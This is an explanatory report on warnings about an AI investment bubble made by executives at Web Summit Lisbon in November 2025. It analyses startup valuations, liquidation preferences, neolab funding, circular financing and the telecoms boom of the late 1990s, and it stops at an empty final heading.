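# Bubble warnings from AI executives at Web Summit Lisbon, November 2025

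## What the executives said in Lisbon

On Tuesday 11 November 2025, the heads of two artificial intelligence companies told CNBC, the American business news channel, that investors were overpricing parts of their industry. They were Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL, a German translation company, and Hovhannes Avoyan of Picsart, which makes a photo and video editing app. Both spoke at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in a week when shares tied to AI were falling. Bankers and fund managers had been giving such warnings for some time, and CNBC's story focused on the fact that people who sell AI were now giving them too.

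The interviews are a small part of a long argument about whether the AI boom is a bubble. In a bubble, prices stay well above what foreseeable earnings justify because buyers hope to resell for more. People in this argument disagree mostly about whether AI companies' reported sales will last and whether the new data centres can earn back what they cost. Whether the companies were overpriced depends a good deal on the answers.

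Web Summit ran from 10 to 13 November at Lisbon's MEO Arena. *Web Summit Lisbon*, an events notice on a European Union website, lists it among the world's largest annual technology conferences (Tothova, 2025). The organiser, Web Summit (2025), reported 71,386 attendees from 157 countries and 2,725 exhibiting startups. Nearly a fifth of the startups worked in AI and machine learning, more than in any other field. Web Summit also reported 1,857 investors, up from 1,066 the year before. Startups attend partly to raise money, and Web Summit said that nearly 200 from its 2024 programme had since raised a total of $715.5 million.

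### Kutylowski and Avoyan

Kutylowski gave a mild warning. In a CNBC story that Newsio reposted as *‘Vibe revenue’*, he called valuations "pretty exaggerated here and there" and saw "signs of a bubble on the horizon". He was optimistic about demand, telling CNBC that everybody understood AI could do "magical things to businesses". But he said businesses were struggling to adopt it, and he did not expect all of them to have it worked out in 2026.

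A valuation is a price for a whole company. A company on a stock exchange gets a new one every trading day as its shares change hands. DeepL is private, so outsiders have to infer its valuation from its latest funding round, a sale of new shares to investors to pay for growth. In May 2024, DeepL (2024) announced a $300 million round at a valuation of $2 billion, led by the venture capital firm Index Ventures. If the $2 billion includes the new money, the investors bought 15% of DeepL, and the valuation is what all the shares would be worth at the price they paid per share. A few keen buyers of a small stake therefore set the valuation of the whole company, and it stands until the next sale.

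DeepL mainly sells machine translation, but it also offers a writing assistant, live speech translation and a service that lets other companies build its translations into their own software. Shortly before the conference, it launched an "agent", a program that carries out tasks on an employee's behalf. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Powered Translation Platform DeepL Considers US IPO*, investors valued the company at $1.085 billion in January 2023, so its valuation had nearly doubled by the 2024 round sixteen months later.

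PYMNTS also relayed a Bloomberg report of 2 October 2025, in which unnamed sources said DeepL had talked to advisers about an initial public offering, a first sale of shares on a stock exchange, at a valuation of as much as $5 billion. Less than six weeks later, Kutylowski, its chief executive, was calling valuations exaggerated. If the sources were right, his own company was then considering a listing at up to two and a half times its last valuation. He may have believed that DeepL deserved the increase and others did not, and nothing in the CNBC interview rules that out. DeepL had still not listed by September 2026, when Kutylowski, in Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026), saw a "lot of advantages" in staying private. *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026), in the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung, reports that DeepL had by then cut a quarter of its jobs and was concentrating on AI products for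 corporate customers.

Avoyan told CNBC that many AI companies were raising money at "tremendous valuations" and "without any revenue", and that this concerned him. He said the market was putting a value on smaller startups that had "just some noise and vibe revenue".

Revenue is what customers pay a company over some period, and profit is what remains after the company pays its costs. Many startups go years without profit because they spend heavily to grow, and investors expect this. Avoyan was describing companies with hardly any sales, which is worse. When a company has no profit, investors often look at its revenue multiple, which is its valuation divided by its yearly revenue.

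Avoyan was talking about companies with almost no sales, but his own company, Picsart, had sold a great many subscriptions. Its basic app is free, and in 2021 a subscription to further editing tools cost $11.99 a month, The Information reported. In August of that year Picsart announced that SoftBank Vision Fund 2, a large Japanese-run technology fund, had led a $130 million funding round at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Picsart put its annualised run rate, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year, at over $100 million. Its valuation was therefore about ten times its run rate, a multiple of ten. A startup with the same valuation and $1 million in sales would have a multiple of a thousand, and the multiple can't be calculated for a startup with no sales.

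In the remarks CNBC published, neither man named a company or gave a number. Kutylowski judged some prices too high, whereas Avoyan compared prices with sales. A high price for a company with no sales is a bubble only if buyers lack good grounds to expect earnings and are counting on selling to a later buyer. Investors sometimes do have such grounds, even when a company has barely begun to sell.

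Avoyan's complaint that smaller startups had almost no sales also doesn't apply easily to the companies whose valuations were making headlines that autumn. Groszkowska and Palchynska (2025), in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, reported that the valuation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion in about a year, and that of its rival Anthropic from $60 billion in March to over $350 billion. But both companies had large and growing sales.

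CNBC's headline was about AI companies admitting they were worried about a bubble, and its evidence from AI companies was these two interviews. David Risher, who runs the ride-hailing company Lyft, was the most emphatic person in the story. He told CNBC that "we are absolutely in a financial bubble", but expected the technology itself to last. François Chadwick, finance chief of the AI company Cohere, described firm demand. Ben Harburg of the investment firm Novo Capital thought a bubble was more likely in data centres than in AI products.

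These interviews date from Tuesday, 11 November 2025, though a date of May 2026 also circulates. CNBC wrote only "Tuesday", but the conference had just one Tuesday, and *Tech execs admit AI is a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) quoted Risher's CNBC interview in Fortune on 14 November. The error probably comes from undated copies of the story. One, a rewrite by The American Bazaar, keeps CNBC's "on Tuesday" and "this week" without saying which week, and adds remarks by two executives who had in fact spoken to Fortune. Web Summit's May 2026 event was in Vancouver, with a reported 20,235 attendees (Jay Minter, 2026).

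### "Vibe revenue"

Avoyan's phrase plays on "vibe coding", which means getting an AI system to write software from a plain description, without needing much technical skill. chiefmartec's *1967 was the Summer of Love* (2025), an article on a marketing technology blog, traces that term to a post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In the blog's view, "vibe" had overtaken even "agentic" as the industry's buzzword by August 2025.

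The phrase "vibe revenue" predates Avoyan's use of it. On 1 October 2025, almost six weeks before the Lisbon interviews, *Let's talk about ARR* (Garfinkle, 2025) quoted an unnamed venture capitalist who complained that much of what startups were reporting was "essentially vibe revenue". CNBC's headline probably brought the phrase to many more people. Ventured's *Vibe Revenue*, an essay on a personal blog, also uses it at length, but the essay is undated, so it can't be used to establish who used the phrase first.

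Garfinkle, a venture capitalist who spoke earlier, meant something different by it. Garfinkle was talking about annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts that a company expects its customers to renew, and objected that startups were counting customers who were only trying a product out. Garfinkle's example of real revenue was Google signing a contract for a data centre, whereas a startup that uses your product for a while "is really not revenue". *Vibe Revenue* makes a similar argument about impulsive, sporadic purchases made out of curiosity or the fear of missing out. For the first three to six months, according to the essay, a graph of such sales looks just like a graph of lasting ones.

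In Lisbon, Avoyan used the phrase to mean that a startup has very little revenue, and CNBC explained it to its readers in that sense. The phrase can also mean revenue that is real, perhaps large, but will disappear. An investor can check for low revenue by reading a startup's accounts. Whether the revenue will last becomes clear only when customers decide whether to renew, which for a yearly contract can be a year after the investor has bought the shares.

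Vibe coding companies were having trouble of the second kind that same week. Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, which sells vibe coding tools, described a "hype slow down" in a follow-up interview with CNBC that Newsio (2025) reposted. He said everyone had wanted to try vibe coding early in the year, when the tools were worse, and "that burnt a lot of people". Many companies that had been making money from it were now making less, he said. Masad had no obvious reason to exaggerate a slump in his own market, so his account is more credible than a rival's would be, but he gave no figures in that passage and did not name the companies.

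### The markets that week

Until then, CNBC observed, warnings about AI valuations had come mostly from investors and finance leaders. The heads of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, David Solomon and Ted Pick, had both spoken of possible corrections, meaning falls in share prices after a long rise. The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, went further.

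Burry criticised how the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, account for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computer chips. The venture capital firm Accel forecast that same week that new data centres for AI would need about $4 trillion over five years. A company pays for its chips at the start but deducts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use them. This yearly deduction is called depreciation. Burry accused the hyperscalers of deducting too little each year and so overstating profits at companies such as Oracle and Meta. He had recently disclosed put options on the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Palantir, so he stood to profit if their shares fell.

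Share prices fell as the conference went on. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, lost 2.3% on Thursday 13 November, the closing day. Falls of that size are unpleasant but not rare. Oracle's shares had dropped 30% in a month, which Edwards attributed to investors' dislike of its plan to borrow more, largely for AI chips. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell steeply after a disappointing forecast. Edwards linked the week's selling to Burry's accusation. That may be right, but worries about debt and CoreWeave's forecast were in the news at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the accusation caused.

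Opinion in finance was less gloomy than these warnings suggest. Fortune (2025) reported on 13 November that share prices had risen relative to earnings but were still well below the peaks of the dot-com boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, Solomon's own bank, wrote that week that AI shares were highly valued, but that the American market did not yet show the broad economic distortions of the late 1990s. This is consistent with Solomon's warning, because prices can be due for a fall without being in a bubble.

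Executives outside finance had been calmer than the market. Two weeks before Web Summit, Fortune (2025) gathered the views of business leaders, almost all of whom expected AI to change their companies permanently even if share prices fell. Ana Paula Assis, a senior vice president at IBM, said at a dinner during the same gathering that companies hesitated to buy AI because they worried the technology would move on and leave them with an outdated system, not because they feared a bubble. A few technology leaders had still used the word "bubble". The American Bazaar's rewrite links to an earlier story in which Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said AI might be an "industrial bubble" whose benefits would still be "gigantic". So CNBC was right to say that the warnings had come "mostly" from finance, and the Lisbon interviews were only partly new.

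### Fortune's dozen executives

CNBC and Fortune both asked executives at the conference whether AI spending was sustainable. For Fortune, Edwards asked a dozen of them and sorted their opinions into three groups.

| Group | Reasoning | Executives whom Edwards quoted |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bubble | Investment far exceeds the revenue of the AI companies that receive it | Laura Chambers (Mozilla), Babak Hodjat (Cognizant) |
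| It is a good bubble | Poor companies will fail and great ones will emerge | Dan Gardner (Code & Theory), David Risher (Lyft) |
| It is not a bubble | Demand for AI far exceeds supply | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Emily Fontaine (IBM), Ami Badani (Arm), Nicolas Sauvage (TDK Ventures) |

Chambers, whose organisation makes the Firefox browser, pointed to AI companies' losses. Hodjat thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were becoming a commodity. They were in the minority. Edwards wrote that about half of the others belonged to the "good bubble" group, and the rest saw a boom with real customers behind it. Smith, for example, said that Microsoft had more demand than it could meet.

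According to the article's headline, technology executives "admit AI is a bubble". Edwards did not publish exact counts, but if three of the twelve called it simply a bubble, adding half of the remaining nine means that seven or eight accepted the word. Whatever the size of the first group, adding half of everyone else makes a majority. The headline is therefore literally true, but a reader who saw only the headline would take it for a confession, when most of the people who accepted the word thought the bubble would leave something valuable behind. The headline also includes Fontaine's phrase "ridiculous amount of investment". Fontaine runs IBM's venture capital fund, and Edwards placed her among those who saw no bubble. In the same conversation she said that she strongly believed the investing would pay off.

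Edwards's groups also address different questions. The first compares investment with revenue, and the third compares orders with what suppliers can deliver. Both could be right at once. A chipmaker can have more orders than it can fill because its customers are spending investors' money that they will never earn back. Kutylowski had complained about the price of companies, which neither comparison addresses.

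A dozen people are too few to represent a conference of 71,000, and Edwards did not claim that they did. Several of those who saw no bubble worked for companies that sell computing or chips, or managed funds that invest in AI, so they knew the order books well and stood to gain if the boom continued. Overall, Edwards thought few people in the arena seemed concerned, even as the Nasdaq was falling.

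Views were similarly mixed at a later Web Summit event in Qatar, held in a week when American software companies lost about $1 trillion in market value because investors feared that AI would make their products obsolete. Founders and investors there told Fox Business that the fear was overblown, but many also granted that AI companies looked expensive (*AI leaders argue software will adapt — not die — but valuations are stretched*).

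## The case that AI startups are overvalued

Avoyan and Kutylowski gave no figures in Lisbon, but readers can check their complaint against the terms on which startups have sold shares. Published valuations overstate what many startups are worth, even if the latest investors paid a sensible price. Critics also say the prices assume growth that few companies achieve, in markets where rivals can quickly copy a product.

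### How a startup gets its price

The price of a small stake sets the valuation of a whole startup, as with DeepL. If an investor pays $100 million for new shares amounting to 10% of the company, newspapers report a valuation of $1 billion. Venture capitalists call this the post-money valuation because it includes the new $100 million, and they call the $900 million without it the pre-money valuation. Investors who think the price is absurd can do little except decline to invest, whereas Burry could bet against Nvidia because its shares trade on an exchange.

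An investor who does buy gets better shares than the founders and employees, who usually hold common shares. Investors in a funding round get preferred shares, which normally carry a liquidation preference. This is a right to take their money back before common shareholders receive anything if another company buys the startup or it closes. If the startup has done well by then, they swap their preferred shares for common ones and take their 10%. Leaving aside any earlier investors, and writing X for the sale price in millions of dollars, the new investor receives

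max(0.1X, min(100, X)).

If the company sold for $200 million, an ordinary 10% stake would bring in $20 million, but the investor's preferred shares would bring in $100 million. The preference raises the investor's payout in any sale below $1 billion. The investor's $100 million therefore bought a tenth of the company plus protection against a low sale price. Multiplying that amount by ten to value the whole company at $1 billion treats every share as if it had the same protection.

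Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, calculated how much difference this makes. They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price for their protected shares, then modelled how much the company might eventually fetch, and when, to work out what that price implied the whole company was worth. For a startup that had already raised $50 million and then raised $100 million on standard terms at a $1 billion valuation, they got $771 million, which makes the published valuation 30% too high. Some of the excess came from shares reserved for employees' future stock options, which the published figure counts although nobody owns them yet.

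The gap widens when the new investor gets better terms. In the model, promising that investor twice their money back in a sale raised the overstatement to 94%. A struggling company can use such a promise to keep its valuation rising. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back and reported a valuation 36% higher than before. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its real value had fallen by 67%.

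Gornall and Strebulaev applied the model to 135 American startups with reported valuations above $1 billion, taking the share terms from legal filings. In the study's final version, they found that the reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value and that nearly half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The payments company Square was one of the more extreme cases. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each, which valued it at $6 billion, and guaranteed the buyers a 20% gain if it later listed on a stock exchange. The model put its value at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing, and it had to give those buyers extra shares worth $93 million.

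These startups predate the current AI boom, so the average may not apply to today's AI startups. The overstatement is also smaller when investors buy more of the company. In the model, it was 14% when a startup raised $400 million at $1 billion. Some AI laboratories sell a sixth or a fifth of their shares at once, so on standard terms their overstatement would be somewhat below the 30% of the basic case. The method also can't detect a bubble, because it treats the price the newest investors paid as fair. If they overpaid, the true value is even lower.

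Selling shares in stages can raise the published valuation further. David Silver, who led the creation of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, incorporated Ineffable Intelligence in London in November 2025. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion. At that point, the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*.

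Forbes found in company filings that investors had bought at two very different prices, according to a Chinese repost of its article, 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高* (2026). Sequoia Capital and others first invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. About a month later, a group including Sequoia invested $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. If the company issued no other shares, the investors paid a total of $1.11 billion for about 35% of it. Their average valuation was therefore $3.2 billion, well below the $5.1 billion valuation after the second investment.

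Brendan Foody, who runs the AI company Mercor, complained that leading investment firms commonly do this and that founders use the higher figure to mislead staff and later investors. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, called the complaint unfair because the later investors had freely offered far more than the early ones were willing to pay. Maguire has a point, since almost all the money came in at the higher price. Employees who join afterwards are the most likely to lose, because their stock options let them buy shares at a price closer to the published valuation than to the average. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes another such round, in three stages, that took the startup Gimlet Labs to about $3 billion, 16 times its previous valuation in the PitchBook database.

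### What a high multiple assumes

Correcting for share terms might take a third off a valuation, which is a small adjustment for companies with hardly any sales. A startup valued at $1 billion with $2 million in yearly sales has a revenue multiple of 500. To justify the same price at a multiple of ten, roughly Picsart's in 2021, it would need $100 million in yearly sales. Reaching that would take about three and a half years if sales tripled every year, and more than five and a half if they doubled every year, which would still be excellent growth.

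After all that growth, the company is worth only as much as it was valued at when the investor bought in. To triple their money, the investor would need sales of $300 million at the same multiple, which means another year of tripling. The company will probably also have sold more shares to pay for its growth, so the investor's 10% stake will have shrunk.

A steep rise in valuation does not always mean a high multiple of revenue. Modal, which rents out computing for AI, raised money in October 2026 at a valuation of $15.75 billion, up from $4.65 billion five months earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, puts its annualised revenue above $1 billion, so the valuation was less than 16 times revenue. Investors at that price still depend on Modal keeping its customers, but they don't need its sales to grow fiftyfold.

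### Companies with nothing to sell

Avoyan's description of companies raising money "without any revenue" fits what investors call neolabs, laboratories that do research first and leave products for later. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, counts $94.3 billion invested since 2024 in 119 neolabs, most of which had no revenue. Kotite and Rosenberg, in *Radical Reads*, put the total lower, at more than $40 billion, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Virgin Unicorn Map* (2026) relays a warning from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni about $29 billion in "virgin unicorns". The totals probably differ because "neolab" has no agreed definition.

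Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known example. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and reportedly another $2 billion in March 2025 (智东西, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注*, 2026). Its valuation reached $32 billion in 2025. It still had no product or revenue in July 2026, when Nvidia took what it called a "substantial" stake (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" and that the money would multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) suggested that a first product might be near.

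Thinking Machines Lab, run by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, before it had released anything. By September 2026 it was negotiating a new round at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. The round was still in preparation in November, when Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. The departures are a problem for the company because its first valuation rested largely on who worked there.

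Investors kept funding such companies throughout 2026:

- Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, raised $180 million in January and $1 billion in October. The second round gave it a valuation of $6 billion, four times January's, and it still had no product, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported.
- AMI Labs, the company of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March.
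- Miles Wang, a researcher leaving OpenAI, was in talks in July to raise $200 million at $2 billion for a drug-discovery startup. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, noted that it had neither a product nor a name.
- Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean founded after leaving Google, raised $1.2 billion in its first round and had hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report that AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* summarised in December.

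For most of these companies, the main financial result so far is more funding, often at a higher price. World Labs, a two-year-old startup founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, went further when the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in AMD shares, Hornstein reported in *Oura, World Labs Show Divergence in VC Exits*. A sale like that lets investors swap their stake for shares they can sell on an exchange. It doesn't show whether the price was reasonable, because buyers are also willing to pay more during a bubble, until it bursts.

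The founders do give reasons to expect earnings. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, argues that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of chips and data, so getting 10% more out of every chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". That is plausible, but investors have little to check it against. Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they sell anything. But a biotechnology company has to pass a series of clinical trials, and investors can reprice it after each result. Leonis found that, without comparable tests for neolabs, investors look at who founded the company, who has joined and how keen other investors are. Strong demand for one round can then become a reason to charge more in the next, which comes closer to showing a bubble than any other evidence here.

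### Who supplied the money

Fontaine of IBM told Edwards that investment in American AI startups totaled $104 billion in 2024 and $160 billion in 2025 by mid-November. That is an increase of more than half with six weeks of the year left. Cravath's *Venture Capital & Growth Equity Insights* (2026) reports that the median pre-money valuation in late funding rounds across all American startups also rose 39%, from $615.5 million in 2024 to $856.5 million in 2025. Because this is a median, the increase wasn't confined to a few very large companies.

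The money is heavily concentrated. AlleyWatch's *The 12 Largest US Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) lists rounds ranging from $200 million to $10 billion, across AI, space and other fields. In November OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in one round, about 7% of Fontaine's total for all American AI startups in most of 2025. A large total is therefore weak evidence about the smaller startups that Avoyan had in mind. Cristian Munteanu of the investment firm Early Game Ventures told Groszkowska and Palchynska that companies building products on top of AI models were, if anything, short of funds.

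Many of the investors also sell to AI companies. Cravath reports that deals with corporate investors made up 68% of the value of American AI deals in 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, holds stakes in Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes. It was also in talks to supply about half of the $5 billion to $6 billion that Thinking Machines hoped to raise (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Critics call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it.

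A supplier can afford to pay more for a company's shares than an ordinary investor can. For example, a chipmaker might invest $1 billion in a laboratory, which then spends $800 million of it on the chipmaker's products. If the chipmaker makes a $500 million profit on that order, the shares have in effect cost it $500 million. An investor with nothing to sell would pay the full $1 billion for the same stake. The prices suppliers pay are therefore weaker evidence of what a company will earn than the prices ordinary investors pay.

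### Why profits may not follow

Laura Chambers of Mozilla told Edwards that AI was simply a bubble, partly because software had become so easy to make. She could build an app in four hours that would once have taken her six months. As a result, people were building a great deal, including "a lot of junk", and only part of it would last. She was also concerned that AI companies, particularly the makers of AI web browsers, were "running at a massive loss". Mozilla's browser competes with theirs, so she has reason to dislike rivals that can sell below cost. But the ease of building software is a serious problem for a startup with a multiple of 500, because its investors are counting on years of growth and a competitor may need only days to copy the product.

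Some European investors had the same worry. Elena Mazhuha of Flyer One Ventures told Groszkowska and Palchynska that many teams had put a chat interface on the same model everyone else used. She said these companies would not survive if the next version of ChatGPT's model could do the job on its own.

Babak Hodjat, the chief AI officer of Cognizant, questioned the valuations of the companies that build large language models. He thought the models were becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price because one supplier's is as good as another's. His evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that early in 2025 had released a model comparable to ChatGPT's at a fraction of the cost. He said that many business tasks did not need a very large model, yet investors valued the model companies on the principle that "bigger is better". Hodjat also believed that large models were bringing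 diminishing returns, but the leading models improved so much over the following year that this seems doubtful. His commodity argument has held up better. The model companies' revenue is growing fast, but they could still end up like airlines, which have enormous sales and often poor profits.

Ali Ghodsi, who runs Databricks, a data software company then valued at $134 billion, was the bluntest critic. At a Fortune conference in San Francisco in December 2025, he said of companies worth billions with zero revenue, "that's clearly a bubble" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies*). He said venture capitalists knew it too, and that some had told him privately they might do better to take six months off. Like Hodjat, he expected low margins on models and thought the money was in software agents that do specific jobs, such as drug discovery. Databricks sells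 the data systems these agents run on, so it would benefit if he is right.

Ghodsi also predicted that circular financing would be "much, much, much worse" in twelve months. Nvidia's 2026 investments support his view that it would get worse, but it is harder to say whether they made it as bad as he feared.

These arguments are in tension. Ghodsi expected the profits to go to applications because models would be cheap. Mazhuha expected weak applications to fail because models would absorb what they did. A critic who thinks the whole industry is overpriced has to argue that competition will be fierce in both models and applications, leaving most of the benefit with customers. That is possible, and it is probably the strongest version of the case, because AI could be as useful as expected and still disappoint shareholders. Kutylowski could then be right about both the "magical things" and the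 exaggerated prices.

### Can a few winners pay for the rest?

Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to do badly and a few to make up for it. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* (2026) applies this reasoning to research laboratories. Sceptics used to doubt that a new team could catch up with the leaders, and the report cites OpenAI and Anthropic as counterexamples. By 2026 both had tens of billions of dollars in annualised revenue. Radical invests in neolabs and led Discovery Loop's first round, so it is defending its own business, but its examples are real. OpenAI's latest round reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), up from $500 billion a year earlier, when the executives in Lisbon were complaining about prices.

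Whether a fund's winners can cover its losses depends on the prices it paid. If a fund divides its money equally among 20 startups and 19 end up worthless, the remaining one has to grow twentyfold in value for the fund to get its money back, and sixtyfold to triple it.

| Valuation of each startup when the fund buys | Winner's value if the fund is to break even | Winner's value if the fund is to triple its money |
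|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| $5 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| $32 billion | $640 billion | $1.92 trillion |

If the fund invests at a $100 million valuation, the winner has to grow to a size that companies reach fairly often. At $5 billion, roughly Ineffable's valuation, it has to become one of a very small number of companies. At Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion, tripling the fund's money would take a company worth 50% more than OpenAI. If the winner issues more shares as it grows and the fund's stake shrinks by half, every figure in the last two columns doubles.

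Liquidation preferences reduce how much the winner must grow. If the 19 failures returned half of what the fund had paid, perhaps because bigger companies bought them for their staff, the winner would need to grow only 10.5-fold for the fund to break even. To triple the fund's money, it would have to grow more than fiftyfold. The preferences therefore protect investors fairly well against loss, which helps explain why investors accept such high valuations, but contribute little to a good return.

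The arithmetic is more favorable for neolab investors as a group. If the $94.3 billion in Leonis's count bought about a fifth of each of the 119 companies, their combined valuation is roughly $470 billion. If one company succeeded on OpenAI's scale and the other 118 failed, the investors' fifth of the winner would be worth $250 billion, more than two and a half times their total investment. Even if that stake were halved, they would still come out slightly ahead. But no fund owns shares in all 119 companies. If each company were equally likely to be the winner, a fund with shares in five of them would have about a one in 24 chance of holding it.

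## The case for a useful bubble, and the case for no bubble

Many of the executives at Web Summit expected AI investors to lose a great deal of money but were still optimistic about the technology. A fund that backs the wrong five neolabs loses its money even if a sixth one changes the world, and these executives cared more about what the boom would build than about who would profit from it. Others were also optimistic about the technology but did not expect such losses. They denied that there was a bubble, arguing that customers wanted more AI than anyone could supply.

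### A bubble that leaves something behind

Risher thought investors were overspending because AI was "transformational technology" and "no one wants to be left behind". But he expected the data centres and the models to have "a long, long life", he said in the CNBC story that Newsio reposted. Dan Gardner, who runs the digital agency Code & Theory, told Edwards that there would be a "tremendous amount of wasted capital", as in the dot-com crash of 2000, when many people lost their money. Amazon and Google also came out of that period and are now among the largest companies in the world.

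Bezos had made the fullest version of the argument on 3 October 2025, at Italian Tech Week in Turin. He contrasted industrial bubbles with financial ones such as the banking crisis of 2008, which he called "just bad". During an industrial bubble, he said, investors fund good and bad ideas alike because they can't tell them apart in the excitement, and society keeps the inventions afterwards. His example was the biotechnology boom of the 1990s. PPC Land quotes him as saying that the investors "all lost money but we did get a couple of life-saving drugs". *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the combined losses of listed biotechnology companies had passed $40 billion by 2004.

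Bezos also cited Amazon, whose share price fell from $113 to $6 after the crash of 2000 while the company gained customers every month. Anyone who bought at the top and sold at the bottom lost 95% of their money, and those who held on needed the price to rise almost nineteenfold to break even. So a crash in AI shares would not show that AI was useless, nor does the success of AI products show that the shares are worth their price.

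Risher, Gardner and Bezos agreed with Kutylowski and Avoyan that investors were paying too much for at least some companies, but they thought everyone else would be better off overall.

At a San Francisco conference the day after the Lisbon interviews, the investor Elad Gil went further and suggested that the model companies might still be worth buying for anyone who expected them to grow another five- or tenfold (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025, *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears*). Ilya Fushman of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins said there that when technology is on the rise, "it's always a bubble". On paper Gil's suggestion paid off, because OpenAI's reported valuation rose two and a half times over the next year. Gil may have expected the companies' earnings to grow, which is an ordinary reason to buy shares, or only their prices, which is how people behave in a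 bubble.

### What the telecoms boom built, and who paid

Bezos's best precedent was fibre-optic cable, which carries internet traffic. The companies that laid it in the late 1990s "literally went bankrupt", he said, but the cable remained and people got to use it. Data centres are more like cable than like drugs, because they too are expensive infrastructure that companies build before they know how much customers will need.

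In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003), Couper, Hejkal and Wolman date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that new technology and new regulation had made the market very hard to forecast, and that the forecasts people relied on were badly wrong.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko wrote in *What caused the telecom crash* that the amount of fibre in long-distance networks grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same four years, better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

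Odlyzko blames two mistakes. One was the builders' belief that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 16 (2⁴), while doubling every four months multiplies it by 4,096 (2¹²).

They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Private lines and similar data services for businesses took up 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and phone calls took up the other 45% and were growing by 10% a year. If those rates had simply continued for four years, total demand would have multiplied by

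0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0,

which is the growth that Odlyzko found. He and a colleague had published the shares and growth rates in 1998, so a builder could have done this sum while the digging was still going on.

NYU's Stern School of Business estimated that the 90 million miles of fibre cost about $30 billion, and listed Global Crossing, 360networks and Winstar among the companies that went bankrupt. The fibre was a small part of the money invested in the industry. A witness told the House Financial Services Committee in 2002 that telecoms companies had raised over $2 trillion from banks and bondholders since 1996. Noam (2006) estimated that telecoms shares lost $4 trillion in value and that network companies halved their capital expenditure.

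The suppliers fared even worse. JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in 2001, and Corning, the largest maker of fibre, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers, as Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported. Yet Odlyzko found no crash in telecoms services, where total revenue was still rising. Bandwidth use grew every year, but the suppliers collapsed because their customers had already bought too much equipment. This is probably the most uncomfortable part of the history for shareholders in Nvidia, which is also a supplier.

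### How long the reuse took

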